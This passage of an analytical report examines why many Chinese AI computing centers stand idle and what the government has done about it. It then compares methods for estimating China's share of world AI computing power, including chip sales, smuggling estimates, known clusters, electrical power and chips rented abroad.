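| 36.8% | CAICT, through 赛格大道 | Card-hours used | Probably a minority of AI cards, 2025 |
| About 30% | Inspur, through 观察者网 | Average GPU utilization | Intelligent computing centers |
| 20–30% | Four sources, through Reuters | Not specified | Local government-backed centers, July 2025 |
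| Up to 80% unused | Chinese outlets, through AIwire | Not specified | Newly built computing resources, early 2025 |
| Up to 80% idle | JPMorgan, through 观察者网 | Not specified | All data centers, 2026 |

### How shortage and idleness coexist

Some operators say they have almost no spare capacity. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said on an earnings call that almost no card in Alibaba Cloud's servers was idle, according to 赛格大道. The computing company 并行科技 reported 90–95% utilization for 2025. 经济日报 reports that a leading model developer stopped taking new subscribers because it was close to the limit of its computing power. As demand grew, the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that Chinese AI models processed each day rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to official figures cited by 科技四少.

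These companies have reasons to report high use, and they may mean only that every card is assigned to a customer or a job. A card can be in use all day and still run at a third of its rated speed, so Wu's statement and Zhang's 30% could both be true.

Good chips are also scarce. 赛格大道 estimates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for at least 4.2 million Chinese-made ones. 郭 mistakenly puts the shortfall in computing power at about 17%, by comparing the 2,185 EFLOPS of June 2026 with "demand" of 2,576.5 EFLOPS. The second number is IDC and Inspur's forecast of capacity for 2026, so the difference mostly measures how much they expected China to build in the rest of the year.

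郭 says most of the idle capacity belongs to older data center companies, small operators and platforms owned by local governments. Their spare cards are little help to a developer who needs 10,000 linked Nvidia chips in one place.

### Why local centers stand idle

Local officials gain from building a center whether or not anyone uses it. 赛格大道 points out that their superiors judge them on investment, racks, PFLOPS and progress against plans, while companies look at card-hours and the cost of running a model. Subsidies also encourage building. Hunan, for example, refunds 10% of equipment and software costs, up to 20 million yuan, for projects above 50 PFLOPS. A project manager told Reuters that investors and local governments expected the state and state-owned companies to be the customers, and built without considering the market. 经济日报 reports that some found out only after construction that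 local companies needed much less computing power than they had planned for.

Local governments also use computing power to compete for companies. *警惕算力招商内卷* (2026), an investigation by the state magazine 瞭望, reports that many hand out "compute vouchers" that pay part of a company's computing bill, and some build centers to attract AI firms. One southern city gives up to 10 million yuan a year per company, ten times the limit in a northeastern provincial capital. Vouchers create some real demand, but if they mainly move companies from one city to another, they raise use at one center by lowering it at another.

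Distance from users is a problem for some kinds of work. Market estimates cited by 郭 put 32.6% of China's AI capacity but only 11% of demand in the west, and 55.9% of capacity and 74% of demand in the east. Some of that imbalance is deliberate under the Eastern Data, Western Computing program. It leaves machines idle only when eastern customers can't use them remotely.

郭 reports network delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai. CAICT gives typical limits of 50 milliseconds for text chat and 200 for generating images or video. A center with a 100-millisecond delay would be too slow for chat but could still generate images or train models, which is one reason to doubt that distance alone explains an empty western center.

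Management and customers seem to affect a center's utilization more than its size does. By 郭's figures, the best centers with thousands of cards reach 60–85% utilization, compared with 25–40% at centers with clusters of 10,000 cards. State-owned and western centers that also have thousands of cards are mostly at only 25–45%. Small centers can't train the largest models, but CAICT considers a few hundred PFLOPS enough for adapting existing models or running them. CAICT also describes a center in Lichuan, a county-level city in Hubei, that was more than 80% full three months after launch. CAICT picked it as a model case, so it is hardly typical, but it shows that a small inland center can find users.

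How much of a center's capacity is used depends heavily on its make of chip. 郭 writes that centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are running close to full and have already sold their new capacity, while most centers with lesser-known brands are idle. Nvidia's CUDA software has tools and libraries built up over years. Chinese chips can usually run the same models, but 观察者网 argues that few match CUDA's engineering efficiency, and a company that switches has to pay to adapt and test its models.

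Better software can fix part of this without new hardware. China Telecom's Guangdong branch tuned the software on an Ascend cluster and raised a large DeepSeek model's output per card to between 2.5 and 4.3 times its earlier level, according to CAICT. At another project, utilization stayed low until engineers from the original supplier tuned the system, and then rose above 80%, 经济日报 reports.

Finally, many centers opened just as their expected customers disappeared. Local planners in 2023 and 2024 expected companies to rent clusters to train their own large models. More than 140 companies registered to build such models in 2024, but only about 10% were still active at the end of the year, according to AIwire. Training now accounts for about a quarter of AI computing, by 郭's figures, and most of the rest goes to running models. The chips can often do both, but a center designed for a few large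 training customers may lack the software and staff to serve hundreds of small ones, or the fast connections that live services need.

### What the government has done about it

The NDRC began a nationwide assessment of data centers in early 2025. One of Reuters' sources said it planned to require new projects to meet a minimum utilization ratio, as well as have purchase agreements, but didn't give the ratio. The Strategist reports a general minimum of 60%, and a ban on new large data centers in cities where existing ones operate below 50%. The effect of such rules depends heavily on how utilization is measured. The national average for rack occupancy, 71.4%, already meets the 60% minimum, but even a good training cluster would fail if the rules refer to GPU utilization.

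According to 科技四少, the NDRC also told developers in October 2025 to put new large facilities in the national hubs first, and in principle allowed none outside them. This should reduce scattered building, but five of the eight hubs are inland, so it won't necessarily bring capacity closer to users.

The government wants a national network through which existing centers can sell spare capacity. Reuters reported that MIIT is working on it with the three state telecom companies and aims for standardized connections between public computing facilities nationwide by 2028. 郭 counts 578 pools of computing resources already connected, across 31 provinces. Spreading one job over different makes of chip is the hard part, because it makes computing much less efficient. Sending each job to a single suitable center avoids that problem, but the customer still has to accept whatever chips the center has.

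A separate national platform monitors capacity and helps direct work to it. In July 2026 it covered 1,450 EFLOPS, or 59% of the national total by 高 and 向's figures. Earlier that month, 科技四少 put the platform's coverage at about 70%, possibly using an older and smaller national total. The platform can help officials find idle machines, but its coverage doesn't measure how much capacity is in use or for sale.

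There is little evidence so far that any of this has raised utilization. CAICT's 36.8% covers only one year, and MIIT's 71.4% would not reflect a change in how busy the servers are. One local platform, in Wuxi near Shanghai, had connected 3,555 P by late 2025 and sold 23.99 million yuan of computing to 17 companies, according to CAICT. At 九章云极's price of 18 yuan per A100-hour, that is about 1.3 million hours, or roughly what 3,555 P of A100 chips could supply in five days. The centers on the platform may have sold much more computing to their own customers outside it.

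## How to estimate China's share of the world's AI computing power

Published figures for China's share of the world's computing power range from 5% to 31%. The most reliable estimates are based on chip counts and put roughly 8–10% of the world's AI computing power inside China at the end of 2025. Including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries raises the share to about 14%, with a wide margin of error. Researchers have also made estimates from known AI clusters and from electrical power, but both methods miss much of China's computing power.

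### Dividing China's official total by a world total

This comparison is usually made in H100-equivalents (H100e), a chip's rated speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion calculations per second in FP16. China's official total of 2,592 EFLOPS in September 2026 therefore equals about 2.6 million H100s, and the December 2025 total of 1,590 EFLOPS about 1.6 million.

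The world total can come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. Its total was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, which gives China a share of 8%. A later total can be estimated from Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, which reports that world capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Nine months at that rate would bring the total to about 41 million in September 2026 and China's share to a little over 6%.

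That is weak evidence of a falling share, because the two Chinese totals come from different agencies. MIIT's own total grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026, about as fast as the world's. A current estimate would use the latest total in Epoch AI's database instead of the 41 million.

Several assumptions go into the division:

- **Number format.** Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, while the Chinese total is in FP16. Most chips are about twice as fast in 8-bit, so their ratio to the H100 stays the same. The mistake to avoid is dividing an FP16 total by the H100's 8-bit speed, which would halve China's share.
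- **Rated speed.** Epoch AI uses "dense" speeds. Some makers also advertise "sparse" speeds, up to twice as high, which apply only when a model can skip part of the arithmetic. If Chinese operators reported those, the official total would be too high.
- **Delivered or running.** Epoch AI counts chips once they are ready to install, while the Chinese total is for capacity already built. If a fifth of the world's chips were still waiting for a data center at the end of 2025, China's share of running capacity would have been 10%.
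- **Old chips.** Epoch AI's data start in 2022 for Nvidia and later for other makers, and do not subtract retired chips. Both effects are probably small, because the last two years of sales make up most of the stock.
- **Missing makers.** Epoch AI tracks Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* has figures for nine smaller Chinese chipmakers, including Alibaba and Baidu. Together they come to about 204,000 H100e, or 1% of the world total.

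ChinaTalk's article counts chips by source, which also provides a check on the official Chinese total. It estimates that by the end of 2025 China had legally bought about 460,000 H100e of foreign chips, smuggled in 452,000 and made 904,000. These add up to 1.8 million, which is 9% of the world total and not far above the official 1.6 million.

The smuggled chips are the least certain part. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts them at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates, one based on chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains and the other on the number and size of sellers on China's gray market. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100e, and the biggest unknown is how much smuggling has gone undetected.

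Owners of smuggled chips may not report them to the government. If the official total left out all 660,000, China's real share at the end of 2025 would have been about 11%. Only China's total changes in this calculation, because Nvidia's sales already include those chips. Epoch AI's separate chip ownership data left out smuggled chips until April 30, 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026), so Chinese shares taken from those data before then are too low.

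Another estimate, on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, uses customs records and Chinese production data. It finds that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Customs records also have gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this difference consistent with smuggling.

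### Counting known clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers about 500 AI systems that came into use between 2019 and early 2025. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources, then estimated each system's speed from its number and type of chips. The United States had about 75% of the systems' total speed and China 15%.

The dataset covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Low coverage would have little effect on the estimate of China's share if it were equally low everywhere, but differences in coverage between countries could change the estimate a lot. China's true share would be about 26% if the search found Chinese capacity half as often as capacity elsewhere, and about 8% if it found Chinese capacity twice as often.

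The 15% figure probably has errors in both directions. Pilz and colleagues include a system only if it had at least 1% of the speed of the world's fastest one when it started up. By March 2025 that meant about 2,000 H100s, so a new Chinese center with 500 cards would have been left out. They also have little information on Google's own chips, which Google used internally and rarely publicized. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, most of it on those chips. Missing that much American computing power could easily explain why 15% is higher than the estimates from chip sales.

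Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data, but they treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds and leave China out of their chart of planned clusters. China's share of the world total could still be smaller than the data suggest, because the American data are also incomplete.

Cluster data are better for questions about individual sites, such as who has the largest one.

### Counting power

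Electrical power is an attractive measure because companies and local governments often announce it years ahead. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) uses an inventory of 9,946 data centers. The researchers looked for public evidence of AI hardware or AI work at each one, and used a statistical model to identify more AI sites from features such as rack density and liquid cooling. Including published expansion plans, they estimate 48.5 GW of AI data centers worldwide by 2030, with 35.3 GW in the United States and 2.5 GW, or 5%, in China.

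The Chinese figure is much too low to be a national total. At half a million P per gigawatt, the machines already running in Ulanqab in November 2026 would account for almost a fifth of it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects 0.35 GW in early 2028 for a Huawei data center in Hohhot, also in Inner Mongolia. That and the 0.7 GW projected for the VNET campus in Ulanqab add up to over 40% of the power that Xie and colleagues expect for the whole country in 2030.

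The official capacity total points the same way. At the same rate, 2,592 EFLOPS would need about 5 GW, twice the 2030 figure.

The figure is low because Xie and colleagues count a site's AI capacity only when they have public evidence that it does AI work. Without that evidence, they classify the site as "unresolved" rather than assume it does none. Their 5% is therefore China's share of the AI capacity they could identify. It would be a fair estimate of China's share of all AI capacity only if Chinese operators published as much about their sites as American ones do.

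Even a complete count of electrical power would not give China's share of computing speed, because chips differ in speed per watt. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of the H100's rated speed but draws 57% as much power. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 77% of the H100's speed for the same power. A country with many such chips will have a larger share of the world's electrical power for AI than of its AI computing speed.

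### Comparing the published shares

CAICT has put China's share of world computing power at 31% for 2023. This share goes with its equipment-based total of 435 EFLOPS and covers all computing, so comparing it with a recent AI share can't show that China has fallen behind.

郭 gives China 14.5% and the United States 68.9% at the end of 2025, but he names no source. He also describes these as shares of all computing power, though the distinction matters less here because AI makes up 95% of China's total by his figures. The shares look like the results of a cluster count, and if so, they have the same coverage problems. Until someone finds the original source, the figures from chip sales and customs records are safer to cite.

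| Estimate | China | United States | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official total divided by Epoch AI's world total | 8% | – | End of 2025 | Capacity in China |
| Same, with the world total extrapolated | 6% | – | September 2026 | Capacity in China |
| ChinaTalk, chips in China only | 9% | – | End of 2025 | Legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
| ChinaTalk, with chips rented abroad | 14% | – | End of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies can use |
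| Epoch AI, customs and production data | About 10% | 72% | 2022 to 2026 | Where chips ended up |
| Pilz and colleagues | 15% | 75% | March 2025 | Known large clusters |
| Xie and colleagues | 5% | 73% | 2030 | Power of identified AI sites, with plans |
| 郭 | 14.5% | 68.9% | End of 2025 | "Computing power", source not named |
| CAICT | 31% | – | 2023 | Computing of all kinds |

Shares of computing power can also be measured by owner instead of location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is close to the 72% located in the United States, but these companies also own data centers in other countries, and other owners have chips in the United States.

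### Chips in China and chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can't legally import some Nvidia chips, but they can use them by renting them in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates this rented capacity at about 1 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate starts from known projects, such as a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. Adding the chips inside China brings the total to 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9–24% of the world total.

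In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated how much computing Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and got almost the same number, about 2.8 million. He hadn't seen the first result, but he warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives much wider bounds, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e for rented capacity alone. The upper bound is the most Chinese companies could be renting, and there is no evidence that they rent anything close to it.

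All of these estimates may soon be out of date. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If Chinese companies lost all the rented capacity in ChinaTalk's estimate, their share would drop from 14% to 9%, but the share of computing power located in China would stay the same.

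Rented chips probably matter more for training than ChinaTalk's article suggests. The article argues that the network delay between China and Southeast Asia rules out large training runs. A reader commented that this delay is no real barrier, which seems right because chips exchange most of their data with others at the same site during training, and the developer can be far away. The same reader thought that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Delay matters more for serving users in China, although many services can tolerate it.

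### Chinese chips and Nvidia chips

According to ChinaTalk, Chinese-made chips supply half of the computing power inside China, but their usefulness depends on the task. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years because Chinese chips have weaker software. China's share measured in H100 equivalents therefore probably overstates its position in training.

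Rated speed may understate China's share of the computing power available for serving users. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because of their low rated speed. But serving a model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, which the H20 does well. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for serving models. Newer Nvidia chips have the opposite effect on China's share. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total rated speed grew 2.6-fold. China has limited access to the newest chips, so its share of serving capacity could be falling even if its share of rated speed is steady.

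Chinese production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte by then.

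The official Chinese total grew by about 1.6 million H100e in the year to September 2026, which seems high given these production figures. Epoch AI's growth rate implies that the world added about 25 million in that year. If Nvidia made 60% of that, Huawei's output, at 4% of Nvidia's, would be at most 600,000. Other Chinese chipmakers, legal imports and smuggling would have to supply the remaining million, which is a lot but possible. Operators may also be reporting higher speeds for their chips than Epoch AI uses.

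### One large site or many small ones

A national share adds up chips that may be thousands of kilometers apart. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Hohhot data center has 81,000 H100e, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, equal to more than 40% of China's official total. The VNET campus in Ulanqab, the larger of the two measured sites in Inner Mongolia, has about 11% of Colossus 2's capacity.

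Having computing power concentrated at one site matters most for training the largest models. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100e, a size Huawei's data center reached about two years later. The size of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. China's 52 or so centers with more than 10,000 cards could make up some of the difference by sharing a training run. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to split training across sites more often as single sites run short of electricity, but connections between sites are much slower than connections within a site.

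Serving users is easier to spread across many centers because each request needs only a small group of chips. Fifty centers with 2,000 cards each can together serve about as many people as one center with 100,000 of the same cards. China's share of the world's computing power is therefore a better guide to its capacity to serve users than the size of its largest site.
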